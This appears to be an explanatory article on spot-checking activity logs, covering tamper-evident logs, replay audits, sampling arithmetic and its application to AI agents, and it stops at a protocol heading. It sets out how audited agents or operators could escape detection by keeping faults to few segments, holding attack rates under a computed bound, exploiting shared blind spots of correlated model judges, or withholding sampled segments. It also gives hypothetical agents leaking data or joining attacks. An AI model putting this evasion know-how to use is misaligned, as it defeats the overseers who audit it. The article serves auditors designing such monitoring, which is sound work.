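# Auditing random samples of activity logs: detection, deterrence and how much to check

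## What is a spot check of a log, and how much does it save?

A spot check of a log is an audit of only part of it. One party runs a computer system that another party relies on, the system logs its activity, and an auditor examines some stretches of the log, at least some of them chosen at random. The method suits systems that produce too much activity to re-examine in full. A company that rents machines from a cloud provider may want to know that its program runs there unaltered, and players in an online tournament may want to know the same about their opponents' copies of the game. More recently, the question has come up for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions through software tools, sometimes for days at a time.

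Checking a sample of a log takes less work than checking all of it, though how much less depends on engineering details. A sample also gives less certainty, and this loss is less straightforward than it first seems, because a fault in one stretch of a log can cause damage in all the later ones.

The audited party controls the machine that keeps the log, so the auditor first needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten it. A tamper-evident log provides this. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes one for networks of machines whose operators may not trust one another. Each entry has a sequence number s, a type t, some content c and a hash h. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function H computes from data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash is computed partly from the previous entry's hash: h(k) = H(h(k−1)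 || s(k) || t(k) || H(c(k))), where || means joining the pieces end to end. A change to entry 50 therefore alters every hash from 50 onwards. With each message it sends, the machine includes a signed statement of its latest sequence number and hash, which commits it to everything logged up to that point. An auditor who holds two such statements can demand the entries that connect them. If the hashes do not link up, the auditor has proof of tampering that any third party can verify. The same test exposes a machine that keeps separate logs for two audiences, since no single chain connects the statements it gave to each.

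### Replay and the two guarantees

An intact log may still record misbehaviour, and to recognise it the auditor needs a standard of correct behaviour. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) describes a general method. The audited software runs inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer), and the layer underneath logs every message that goes in or out. It also logs every event that the software could not have determined by itself, such as a hardware interrupt, and the exact point in the execution at which the event arrived. The auditor then runs a clean copy of the same software, the reference software, and gives it the logged inputs at the logged moments, which is called replay. The clean copy must retrace the original run, and any difference between its outputs and those in the log counts as a fault.

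The definition of a fault is narrow. A machine is correct if the reference machine, starting in the same state and receiving the same network inputs, could have produced the same network outputs. A bug in the reference software therefore replays faithfully and passes. False local input also passes. For example, a player could run an aiming program on separate equipment and feed its movements in through the USB port, and the log would contain only plausible mouse movements. Still, the researchers collected 26 cheats for the game Counterstrike from discussion forums and found that replay would expose all of them in their existing form, because each had to be installed inside the virtual machine. Replay would expose at least four of them no matter how a cheater rebuilt them.

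A full audit, which checks the entire log, guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if the machine is faulty, the audit reports a fault and produces evidence that outsiders can verify. Accuracy means that if the machine is not faulty, no audit reports a fault and no valid evidence against it can exist. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) prove both in the technical-report version of *Accountable Virtual Machines*. The proof of completeness starts from the signed statements, which give the auditor either the true set of messages that honest parties saw or evidence of tampering. The log also commits the machine to one particular run that supposedly produced those messages, and the auditor replays that run on the reference software. If the machine is faulty, no run of the reference software produces those messages from the same inputs, so the replay breaks off or gives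 different messages, whatever the operator wrote into the log. The auditor therefore does not have to trust the recording layer, even though it runs on the operator's machine.

Spot checks preserve accuracy. An honest machine passes however few segments the auditor replays, so sampling causes no false accusations. It does weaken completeness, because the audit reports a fault only if the fault shows up in at least one of the checked segments, and the auditor can miss faults elsewhere in the log.

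PeerReview's designers had already made a similar trade-off to reduce the number of machines that must watch each other. Detection is certain only if every machine has enough witnesses that at least one must be honest. In a network of 1,000 machines of which up to a tenth may be faulty, that means 100 witnesses each. If the network's members accept a one-in-a-million chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses, 9 each are enough, according to the formula that Haeberlen and colleagues give for PeerReview.

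### What a full audit costs

Replay takes up most of the time in a log audit. Haeberlen and colleagues timed a complete audit of a Counterstrike server whose log covered 2,216 seconds. Compressing the log took 34.7 seconds and decompressing it took 13.2. Checking its entry format, signatures, acknowledgements and message order took 6.9 seconds. Replaying it took 1,977 seconds, about 97% of the audit and nearly as long as the recorded session. Replay repeats every computation the server made, and it was slightly shorter than the session only because it skips periods when the processor was idle.

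The check of form takes about a third of one percent of the work of the full audit (6.9 against 1,977), so an auditor can run it on the whole log and sample only for the replay. The auditor is then certain to detect tampering with the record. Chance affects only whether the auditor catches incorrect behaviour in a genuine record.

Full replay is practical for a half-hour game. Players' computers have idle processor cores, and when each player audited two others during play, the frame rate fell from 137 to 104 frames per second, which is still fast. Fully replaying a service that runs all year would take roughly one machine, busy all year, for every machine under audit. A customer with that many spare machines probably wouldn't need to rent from a cloud provider. The paper recommends spot checks for such services.

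### How one segment becomes checkable alone

To replay minute 40 of a run, the auditor needs the machine's state at minute 40, meaning everything in its memory and on its disk. Without a saved copy, the auditor has to replay the first 39 minutes to reconstruct that state. The recording layer therefore saves a snapshot of the state at intervals. The part of the log between two consecutive snapshots is called a log segment, and a spot check samples these segments.

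The audited party supplies the snapshot, though, and might doctor it. A hash tree guards against this. The recording layer splits the state into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in groups until a single value remains. It writes that value into the log at every snapshot, so the hash chain and the signatures cover the state as well as the messages. An audit of one segment then goes as follows.

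1. The auditor obtains the segment and the signed statements that belong to it, and checks that the hashes link up.
2. The auditor downloads the snapshot from the start of the segment, or only those blocks that the replay turns out to touch, recomputes the tree's top value and compares it with the one in the log.
3. The auditor loads this state into the reference software, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones.
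4. At the end, the auditor hashes the state that the replay has reached and compares the result with the top value that the machine logged at the closing snapshot.

The comparison in step 4 links each segment to the next. The first segment starts from a software image that the auditor already trusts, so if every segment ends in exactly the state from which the next one begins, checking all of them one at a time amounts to a full audit. When the auditor skips a segment, that link is missing. The hash tree still proves that the next snapshot is the one the machine recorded at the time, but not that a correct machine could have reached that state.

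Haeberlen and colleagues also set up a database to test spot checks, because games can feasibly be audited in full and so made a poor test. For 75 minutes, a client in one virtual machine ran a standard benchmark against a MySQL server in another, with a snapshot every five minutes. Each snapshot took 5 seconds on average to record. The disk part held only changes since the previous snapshot and came to between 1.9 and 91 MB. The memory part was always about 530 MB because the prototype dumped the machine's whole memory, though the researchers thought this could shrink considerably. They then audited every possible chunk of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 consecutive segments, except chunks at the very start of the log, which need no snapshot and contain little activity.

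The time and the data transferred both grew roughly in proportion to the length of the chunk, plus a fixed overhead per chunk for moving the snapshots and decompressing data. Chunks of equal length never differed by more than 10%. Checking a fifth of a log therefore takes about a fifth of the time and data transfer of a full audit, plus the overhead. Three scattered segments incur that overhead three times, while three consecutive segments incur it only once. These measurements come from a single workload on a single prototype, and a modern system would have different constants. It should still have a fixed overhead and an amount of work that grows with chunk length, since any check has to load a state before it can replay anything.

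The fixed cost makes the spacing of snapshots a real choice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a link of 100 megabits per second connects the machine to the auditor, so that a 530 MB memory image takes about 42 seconds to arrive, and that replay runs at the speed of the original. Leaving disk changes and decompression aside, the prototype's figures then work out like this:

| Time between snapshots | Recording time, as a share of running time | Memory images per hour | Cost of checking one segment | What one hour of auditing covers |
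|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.3% | 32 GB | 102 seconds | about 35 segments, 35 minutes of log |
| 5 minutes | 1.7% | 6.4 GB | 342 seconds | 10 or 11 segments, 53 minutes of log |
| 30 minutes | 0.3% | 1.1 GB | 1,842 seconds | about 2 segments, 59 minutes of log |

With snapshots a minute apart, an auditor can make 35 short checks in an hour, but over 40% of that hour goes into transferring memory images. With snapshots half an hour apart, nearly the whole hour goes into replay, but the auditor can check only two segments of the log. Wide spacing is better for catching a violation that happens once, because it covers more minutes of the log. If the violation recurs here and there through the week, 35 scattered checks are far more likely to hit an instance than two long ones. Better engineering can reduce this tradeoff. The paper cites work on virtual machines that took incremental snapshots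 up to 40 times per second with interruptions of a few milliseconds, and an auditor who fetches only the blocks that a replay accesses avoids most of the transfer.

### Faults that outlive their segment

One of the Counterstrike cheats gives a player unlimited ammunition by repeatedly overwriting the ammunition count in the game's memory with a constant. Every overwrite is something the reference software would not do, so replaying practically any segment in which the player keeps shooting will expose the cheat.

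A variant of this cheat could write a million into the same place once, in the second minute, and then delete itself. The segment containing the second minute fails on replay, but the next one starts from a snapshot that already contains the altered number. The reference software then counts down from it one shot at a time, just as the cheater's machine did, so every later segment passes. An auditor could check every segment except the second minute's and find nothing, although the cheater benefits in all the later ones.

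When auditors replay a segment from a snapshot, they can't detect a fault that happened earlier, because the snapshot already includes the faulty state. This is the main loss in moving from full audits to spot checks, and it is worse than the arithmetic of sampling suggests. A fault with lasting effects is no easier to find than a momentary one, because only the segment with the original wrong step reveals it. For an account with stolen privileges or a weakened encryption key, the chance of detection is the chance of drawing that one segment.

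Haeberlen and colleagues advise auditors to add to the random sample any segments in which a fault would most likely have lasting effects, such as those covering initialisation, authentication and key generation. If a result looks suspicious, they suggest checking the most recent segment first and working backwards. They think spot checks work best for applications in which the faults of interest recur and a single instance does limited harm. They also recommend them for applications that often reset their state, because a reset wipes out whatever an undetected fault left behind, and for cases in which a chance of detection is enough to deter attackers.

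Even a full audit finds the culprit only after the harm is done. Haeberlen and colleagues note in the PeerReview paper that accountability alone is not sufficient where a fault has serious and irrecoverable effects, and give the examples of deleting every replica of a file and dispensing cash from a machine.

### Checking an AI agent

An AI agent's log holds different material from a virtual machine's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. The log can still be divided into segments, bounded by saved states of the agent's environment, but checking one means something different than it does for a virtual machine. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for sealing and replaying agent runs. Its four modes range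 from running everything again with the original model and environment to a "forensic" mode that executes nothing and reconstructs the timeline for inspection.

Exact replay is the hardest of these to arrange, because language models do not normally produce the same output each time they receive the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A difference in the last digit can change which token (a word or piece of a word) the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, always picking its most likely next token, and produced 80 different outputs. One remedy, presented in *LLM-42* (2026), is a server that generates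 text in the usual fast way, recomputes it in a fixed order before releasing it, and rolls back wherever the two versions differ. But the operator has to install something like this before the run, and an auditor cannot add it afterwards.

The auditor can instead compare outputs within a tolerance. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, and over 98% of tokens then match. For each token that differs, the auditor measures how strongly its own copy of the model preferred another choice. It averages these scores over many tokens and flags the batch if the average passes a threshold calibrated on trusted runs. With 300 tokens, the auditor could tell almost without error whether the provider had compressed the model's numbers to 4 bits. The check also takes less computation than generating the text again, because a model reads finished text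 at three to five times the throughput at which it writes. However, the auditor will sometimes flag an honest operator, which never happens with replay of a virtual machine. How often this happens depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

Both kinds of comparison show that the specified model, run as specified, produced the logged actions. They don't show whether those actions were allowed, which is a large gap when the model is an agent. If the model itself decides to copy a customer list to the wrong place, a faithful replay will copy it there again and the check will pass, just as it would if the reference software had a bug. To find misconduct by the agent rather than by its operator, a person or another model has to read the trace and judge whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

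The software around the model can also keep a replay from matching the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and executed the archived code again without calling any model. They counted a run as reproduced when the printed outputs, the database changes and the evaluator's verdict all matched. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the 26 additional runs had failed at first because of harmless differences in the text of expiring login tokens, which a naive auditor would have mistaken for faults. In four cases, the outputs and verdict matched but the phone app's database ended up with different contents. A check that compares only what the agent printed would have missed those four,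 so audits of agents should keep the comparison of end states in step 4.

The tools for this are still new. NovaFabric's default mode takes the model's answers from the stored record but still sends the agent's tool calls to live systems, and only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads ran to completion when Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested it. Checking more of a log also cannot reveal events that never reached it. The design goals in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system for agents, expressly exclude completeness, so the recorder protects only the events it receives. With accountable virtual machines, every honest correspondent kept signed statements about messages and could use them to expose an omission. An agent's file operations and web requests often have no correspondent that keeps such statements.

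For deciding how much to check, most of these differences can be summarized by the recognition rate q, the probability that a check of a faulty segment identifies the fault. Deterministic replay has q = 1 for any departure from the reference software that shows in the segment. A tired reviewer skimming a long trace for subtle misconduct might have a q of one half or less. An auditor can estimate q for reviewers by planting known faults and counting how many they find. The auditor also needs to set the sampling rate p, the probability of checking any given segment.

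An agent that works around the clock for a company might produce a weekly log that divides into 1,000 segments of about ten minutes each. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per segment, a full audit takes 167 hours a week, the working time of four people. Checking 50 randomly chosen segments takes a little over eight hours, or one person's day, so p = 0.05. If the agent does something wrong in only one segment, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer doesn't open that segment.

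## How likely is a random sample to catch a fault?

If the agent misbehaves in several of the 1,000 segments in its weekly log, the reviewer has to open only one of the faulty segments to find out, so the more there are, the more likely detection is.

It is easiest to calculate the chance of missing all of them. Suppose a log has n segments, k of them faulty, and the auditor draws m different segments at random. The first draw misses with probability (n−k)/n. If it does, n−1 segments remain, of which n−k−1 are sound, so the next draw misses with probability (n−k−1)/(n−1). Multiplying the factors for all m draws gives

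P(miss) = (n−k)/n × (n−k−1)/(n−1) × … × (n−k−m+1)/(n−m+1),

and the detection probability is 1 minus this product.

The auditor can also check each segment independently with probability p. The auditor then misses each faulty segment with probability 1−p and all k with probability (1−p)^k, so the detection probability is 1−(1−p)^k. This rule works while the log is still growing, because the auditor doesn't need to know n. However, the workload varies. With p = 0.05 and 1,000 segments, it averages 50 checks but will be between 36 and 64 in most weeks.

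Opening a faulty segment only helps if the reviewer recognises the fault. The review therefore catches a given faulty segment with probability pq, and the chance of catching at least one of k faulty segments becomes 1−(1−pq)^k. The results for the weekly log of 1,000 segments are as follows.

| Faulty segments (k) | Exactly 50 segments checked, q = 1 | Each segment checked with p = 0.05, q = 1 | Same, q = 0.5 | Same, q = 0.2 |
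|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.3% | 40.1% | 22.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 63.4% |

The two ways of sampling give almost the same answer, so the simpler formula is good enough for most purposes. Since p and q enter only as a product, 50 checks by a reviewer who recognises half of all faults are as likely to catch a fault as 25 perfect ones. If a reviewer has a fixed number of hours and reading twice as slowly raises q from 0.4 to 0.7, the reviewer covers half as many segments and pq falls by an eighth, so reading fast would be better.

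The formulas hold wherever the faults are in the log, because all the randomness comes from the draw. If the auditor draws each segment separately, the sample is as likely to include at least one of ten consecutive faulty segments as one of ten scattered ones. This is no longer true if the auditor checks one block of 50 consecutive segments in order to move fewer snapshots. When the ten faulty segments are also consecutive, a block with a random starting point includes at least one of them only about 6% of the time, compared with 40% for 50 separate draws.

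### Why the length of the log hardly matters

Suppose that a fixed share f of the segments is faulty, say 1%. Each check then has about a 1% chance of hitting a faulty segment, and the probability that m checks all miss is about (1−f)^m, which doesn't depend on the length of the log. To have a 99% chance of detecting a fault, an auditor needs 368 checks in a log of 1,000 segments, 448 in a log of 10,000 and 459 in a log of a million. The shortest log needs fewer checks because the sample covers more than a third of it.

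This means that sampling takes very little work for large collections, and researchers used it for stored data before anyone applied it to AI. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) considered a client who wants to check that a server still holds a large file without downloading it again. The client asks the server for proofs about a random set of blocks. The client stores only a constant amount of information to check the answers, and the messages are also small and constant in size. If the server has lost 1% of the blocks, checking about 460 random blocks gives a 99% chance of detecting the loss, whether the file has a million blocks or a billion.

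If the server has lost a single block out of a billion, the same 460 checks will almost certainly miss it. The client can protect against such small losses by encoding the file with some redundancy before uploading it. For example, it can use a code that rebuilds the whole file from any 90% of its blocks. Losing one block then does no harm, and the server would have to delete more than 10% of the blocks to destroy any data, which 44 checks would detect with 99% probability. Activity logs have no such protection, because if an agent sends money to the wrong account in one segment, the other 999 segments can't undo the transfer.

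*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests that independent auditors at AI companies pick pieces of research at random and question the responsible staff, who answer without AI assistance, to see whether they understand what they approved. If staff would fail in 25% of cases, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance requires 44 audits if the failure rate is 10%, and 90 if it is 5%. These numbers don't depend on how much research the company produces, so 17 audits a quarter would work as well for a company with 10,000 projects as for one with 1,000.

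Bodkin and colleagues calculate this by assuming that failures are independent of one another. They do not need that assumption if projects are drawn at random from the full list, because failures concentrated in one department are then as easy to hit as failures spread across the company. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If 25% of projects should fail an audit but staff can bluff their way through half of those audits, it takes 35 audits to have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure.

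### Attacks that touch few segments

A violator who understands the arithmetic will try to keep k small. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, or train it further on the customer's own data. The paper's system, AFTUNE, divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers of the neural network over a few training steps. During training, the provider sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks to be recomputed in a part of a processor that the provider cannot tamper with.

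Jin and colleagues put the detection probability at about 65% when the provider has corrupted 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten. The product formula gives 65.3% and the shortcut 1−(1−p)^k gives 65.1%, so the difference is small with ten checks.

In their estimates for an eight-billion-parameter model, the chance of detection depends heavily on the type of cheating. A provider that skips half of the training steps has to invent results for every block in those steps, so checking 5% of all blocks catches it with 99.3% probability. A provider that poisons a tenth of the training data corrupts only the blocks where the data enter. The blocks downstream process the bad input correctly and pass the check, much like the later segments in the ammunition cheat. Checking 20% of the blocks therefore catches this provider only 35.9% of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that the attacker's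 best strategy against random sampling is to confine the corruption to as few blocks as possible.

The customer can respond by making the blocks smaller. When a provider replaces all of the model's layers at one training step, a 20% sample detects it with 87.3% probability if each block spans four layers, and with 98.0% if each spans two. Halving the blocks doubles the number of faulty ones, while the work for a 20% sample stays roughly the same. But smaller blocks require more hashing during the run. Going from blocks of four layers and eight steps to two layers and four steps raised the extra training time from 21% to 36%. Shorter log segments have the same advantage only if the misconduct lasts long enough to span several of them, and a one-second action occupies one segment however finely the auditor divides the log.

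The customer can also concentrate on the blocks that a particular attack has to touch. Jin and colleagues give the example, from earlier research, of an attack that used 1,401 poisoned training samples. With four steps to a block, these would spread over at least 22 of the blocks where data enter. A customer who checks 10% of those blocks, and no others, would detect the attack 90% of the time, since 1−0.9^22 = 0.90. But a customer who only checks the data entry points would miss tampering anywhere else.

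If a violation needs only one segment, the chance of detecting it is p, the fraction of segments checked. In a log of 1,000 segments, a 95% chance of catching it takes 950 checks, so the auditor might as well check them all. For a fixed number of checks, a longer log lowers the chance of detection. Fifty checks have a 5% chance of catching the violation in a log of 1,000 segments, but only a 0.5% chance in a log of 10,000.

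### What a clean sample proves

Most samples from a well-behaved agent will contain no faults, and the auditor can use a clean sample to put an upper limit on the faulty share. If that share is f, all m checks will come back clean with probability (1−f)^m, ignoring the small correction for drawing without replacement. The auditor can rule out values of f that would make a clean sample very unlikely. Setting (1−f)^m = 0.05 gives approximately f = 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After m clean checks, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the faulty share is below about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

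For 50 clean checks, the bound is 6%, or 60 segments out of 1,000. The exact formula for a sample of 50 from 1,000 is slightly tighter and rules out 57 or more faulty segments. So a reviewer who has spent a whole day on the log and found nothing still can't rule out that the agent misbehaved in 50 segments that week. The general bound is 3/(mq), where m is the number of checks and q is the share of faults the reviewer recognises, so a reviewer who recognises only half of the faults has a bound of 12%.

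The rule also shows that stronger claims require many more clean checks. To say that fewer than one segment in 1,000 is faulty, an auditor needs about 3,000 clean checks, three times the number of segments in the weekly log. Sixty weeks of clean samples would provide that many, but they would support the claim only if the agent behaved the same way throughout. An update to the underlying model in week 40 would make the earlier weeks much less informative.

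The probability that a log is fine depends partly on what the auditor believed before sampling, so a 95% bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the log is fine. Suppose an auditor thinks there's a 10% chance that the agent misbehaved in exactly one segment and a 90% chance that it did nothing wrong. After a clean sample of 50 segments, the 10% falls only to 9.5%. If the auditor had instead assigned that 10% to the agent misbehaving in 100 segments, the same sample would have reduced it to about one in 2,000. Such a sample is therefore strong evidence against widespread misconduct but very weak evidence against a single act.

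### Repeated audits and patient attackers

The chance of catching an agent that keeps committing violations grows with each audit. If an agent commits one violation a week and the auditor checks 5% of each week's segments, the chance of catching it at least once within a year is 1−0.95^52, or 93%. The expected wait until the first detection is 1/0.05, or 20 weeks. With q = 0.5, the weekly chance of detection falls to 2.5%, so the expected wait becomes 40 weeks and the chance within a year drops to 73%.

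*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) derives more general formulas for detecting a compromised registry, where the registry decides which AI agents may contact one another. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and sends requests with known correct answers. For instance, it registers an agent, revokes it, and then tries to reach it, which should fail. Suppose a compromised registry misbehaves on a share α of all requests, and a check recognises misbehaviour with probability q. One check detects misbehaviour with probability αq, and a cycle of m checks detects it with probability s = 1−(1−αq)^m. If the cycles are a time δ apart, the expected time to detection is δ/s.

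They also tested this on a working system. The registry misbehaved on 30% of requests, and the auditor ran a cycle every 15 seconds, with three checks that could detect the attacks. The formula predicts 3.6 detections in the first minute, and the observed number was in line with that. This is weak evidence that the formula describes real attackers, because the researchers programmed the registry to misbehave at random, as the formula assumes. The test mainly shows that the auditing software works.

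An attacker who knows the audit schedule can lower the risk of detection by misbehaving on fewer requests. Laws and colleagues calculate that, to stay hidden for a time T with probability 1−ε, the attacker must keep the attack rate α at or below [1−(1−ε)^(δ/(mT))]/q. With four checks every 15 seconds (m = 4, δ = 15 seconds) and q = 1, an attacker who accepts a 10% risk of discovery within one minute can misbehave on at most 0.66% of requests. Keeping the same risk over a longer period requires a lower rate. To detect an attack rate α within T with probability 1−ε, the auditor must run the cycles no further apart than mT × ln(1−αq)/ln(ε).

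An attacker who slows down stays hidden for longer but doesn't commit more violations, on average, before being caught, as long as the auditor keeps sampling at the same rate and the attacker can't tell which segments will be sampled. In the weekly log, every violation has a 5% chance of discovery. An agent that accepts a 10% total risk can commit two violations, because 0.95² is about 0.90, whether they are on the same day or a year apart. If agents continue until they are caught, the auditor catches them on their twentieth violation on average, or more generally on violation number 1/(pq). Slowing down does help if the audits eventually stop, or if the attacker only needs two or three violations.

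### Random witnesses and random forwarding

PeerReview is a system for networks of machines that may not trust one another. Each machine has a set of witnesses that audit its log. Two parts of the design use random sampling, and the same kind of formula applies to both.

If a share φ of the machines is faulty and each machine has ψ randomly assigned witnesses, the probability that all of a given machine's witnesses are faulty is φ^ψ. In a network of N machines, the probability that at least one machine has only faulty witnesses is 1−(1−φ^ψ)^N. With 1,000 machines, a tenth of them faulty, nine witnesses per machine reduce this risk to about one in a million. With 10,000 machines and the same share faulty, ten witnesses per machine are enough for the same risk, whereas eliminating the risk would take 1,000.

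If all the witnesses assigned to a faulty machine are also faulty, the machine escapes every audit until the assignment changes. Repeated violations don't make it more likely to be caught, whereas they do when segments are sampled at random each week. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore consider some turnover among witnesses desirable when the witness sets are small.

The other use of sampling concerns machines that keep two versions of their log. Suppose machine A sends a message from its secret second version to an accomplice, machine B. The message includes a signed statement that doesn't match A's official log. B will not report it, but B's witnesses will find it when they audit B and should send it to A's witnesses. If each of B's nine witnesses sends it to each of A's nine, the statement is sent 81 times, though one transmission is enough if both the sender and the receiver are honest.

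Haeberlen and colleagues therefore let each witness forward a statement only with some probability ξ. To find the right value, start with one of the ψ² possible transmissions. It does its job if the sender forwards the statement and both ends are honest, which has probability ξ(1−φ)². If the transmissions are independent, they all fail with probability [1−ξ(1−φ)²]^(ψ²). This must not exceed Pm, the probability of a miss that the designers are willing to tolerate. Solving for ξ gives

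ξ ≥ (1 − Pm^(1/ψ²)) / (1−φ)².

The technical report on PeerReview contains the same derivation and result, but the conference paper by Haeberlen and colleagues has (1−Pm)^(1/ψ²) in place of Pm^(1/ψ²). In effect, this uses the tolerated chance of a miss as the required chance of a catch. It must be a slip, because ξ would then fall to zero as Pm does, and a network set to allow no misses would never forward anything. For nine witnesses, a tenth of machines faulty and Pm = 0.01, the correct formula gives ξ = 6.8%, or about 5.5 transmissions per statement instead of 81. The conference paper's formula gives 0.015%, or about one transmission for every 80 statements, and the witnesses would then miss 99% of cases.

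With the correct formula, the number of transmissions per statement hardly grows as the witness sets get larger. It approaches ln(1/Pm)/(1−φ)², which is 5.7 in this example, even if each machine has 100 witnesses and 10,000 transmissions are possible. Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that PeerReview can serve more than 10,000 machines if it uses both forms of sampling, whereas the version that guarantees detection is limited to hundreds.

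The derivation treats the 81 transmissions as independent, which is only approximately true because they share senders and receivers. If three of B's witnesses are faulty, 27 transmissions become useless at once. Averaging over the possible numbers of faulty witnesses on each side gives a chance of a miss of about 1.3%, rather than 1%. Here, raising ξ slightly makes up for the difference. Assuming independence can cause a much larger error when the checks themselves have something in common.

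### When every check has the same blind spot

A recognition rate of one half can mean that a careless reviewer has a 50% chance of missing any fault each time it appears, or that the reviewer always recognises half of the possible kinds of fault and never notices the rest. For a single faulty segment of an unknown kind, the chance of recognising the fault is the same in both cases. The table below shows what happens when an agent repeats the same kind of fault.

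| Faulty segments (k) and share of log checked | Careless reviewer | Reviewer with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 faulty, 5% checked | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 faulty, 5% checked | 22.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 faulty, 5% checked | 92.0% | 49.7% |
| 100 faulty, all checked | almost 100% | 50% |

A careless reviewer gets many chances to notice a fault and eventually does, but a reviewer with a blind spot misses certain kinds of fault every time. If b is the probability that the fault is of a kind the reviewer can't see, the detection probability is (1−b) × [1−(1−pq)^k], where q now refers only to faults the reviewer can recognise. This can't exceed 1−b, however high the sampling rate. If the violator knows the blind spot, the detection probability can fall to zero, because they can commit only faults that the reviewer can't see.

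Auditors usually estimate q by planting known faults. This doesn't separate the two cases unless they break the results down by kind of fault, and it covers only the kinds that somebody thought of planting. Replay also misses bugs in the reference software, even when the auditor replays every segment.

Adding more reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different things. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models this with a method from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a fault hits a weakness that all the reviewers share, and they all miss it. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability r. The chance that k reviewers all miss it is then γ + (1−γ)r^k. Adding reviewers quickly shrinks the second term, but the chance that they all miss the fault never falls below γ.

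In one experiment, nine language-model judges from seven model families were together worth about two independent votes. For n equally correlated judges, the number of independent votes is n/(1+(n−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two. The experiment's result implies a ρ of about 0.44, so even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. If each judge misses 10% of faults, γ, the share of faults that every judge would miss, could be as high as 4.6%. Two reviewers who also miss 10% each, but whose weaknesses are unrelated, would both miss only 1% of faults, so they could catch more than any number of reviewers from the correlated panel.

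These figures are rough. The judges in the experiment were rating generated text, not looking for misconduct in logs, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that 4.6% is the largest value of γ that fits the data, so the true value could be much lower. The general problem is well established, though. They cite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions still failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Different reviewers seem to find the same cases hard even if they have nothing else in common.

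This is a reason for an auditor with 50 checks a week not to give them all to the same reviewer. If a language model from the same family as the agent reads every sampled segment, it may overlook the same faults that the agent failed to recognize. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend using a model from another vendor, along with fixed rules for the most important checks, such as a program that matches every payment to an invoice. If the auditor moves ten of the 50 checks to a different method, the remaining 40 are still nearly as likely to catch a widespread fault that the main reviewer can see, and the other ten have some chance of catching faults that the main reviewer would never find.

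A random sample is more likely to catch a fault when many of the audited agents share the weakness that causes it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent and reviews the complete logs of ten chosen at random, and the reviewers recognize every fault in the logs they read. If something in the copies' common instructions leads half of them to join in an attack on another company's servers, the sample has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of those copies. If a single copy opens a patient's medical file without permission, the chance of catching it is 1%, and the company would have to review 500 agents to raise that to one half.

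## How can the sample be drawn so that nobody can rig it?

These probabilities hold only if the operator of the audited system can't influence which segments the auditor opens and can't alter those segments after learning which they are. An operator who can do either is unlikely to be caught, however large the sample. To prevent both, the operator and the auditor have to take four steps in a fixed order.

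1. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the whole log, usually a hash, which fixes its contents.
2. The two sides draw the sample with randomness that nobody knew at the time of the commitment.
3. The operator discloses the selected segments, and the auditor checks that they match the commitment.
4. The auditor counts every selected segment that the operator fails to produce as faulty.

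If the sample is drawn before the operator commits to the log, an operator who learns that segment 412 was chosen can rewrite that segment. The hash chain prevents this only if someone outside already holds a signed copy of a later hash. In PeerReview, machines give each other such copies with every message. An AI agent often doesn't communicate with anyone who keeps them, so its operator has to deposit the latest hash with an outside party. The operator then has up to the full interval between deposits, such as an hour or a week, to edit the log.

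The second step fails if anyone knows the random values too early. If the auditor lists 50 ten-minute segments to check on Monday morning and the operator gets hold of the list, the agent has to behave for only about eight hours that week. Without the comparison in the third step, the operator could hand over invented segments.

Leaving out the fourth step can greatly reduce the chance of detection. Suppose ten of the 1,000 segments in the weekly log are faulty, and the auditor checks 50 and will accept that one file per audit was corrupted. The operator can then withhold one faulty segment, so the audit succeeds only if the sample includes at least two faulty segments. This lowers the chance of detection from 40% to about 9%.

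### The NoCherry protocol

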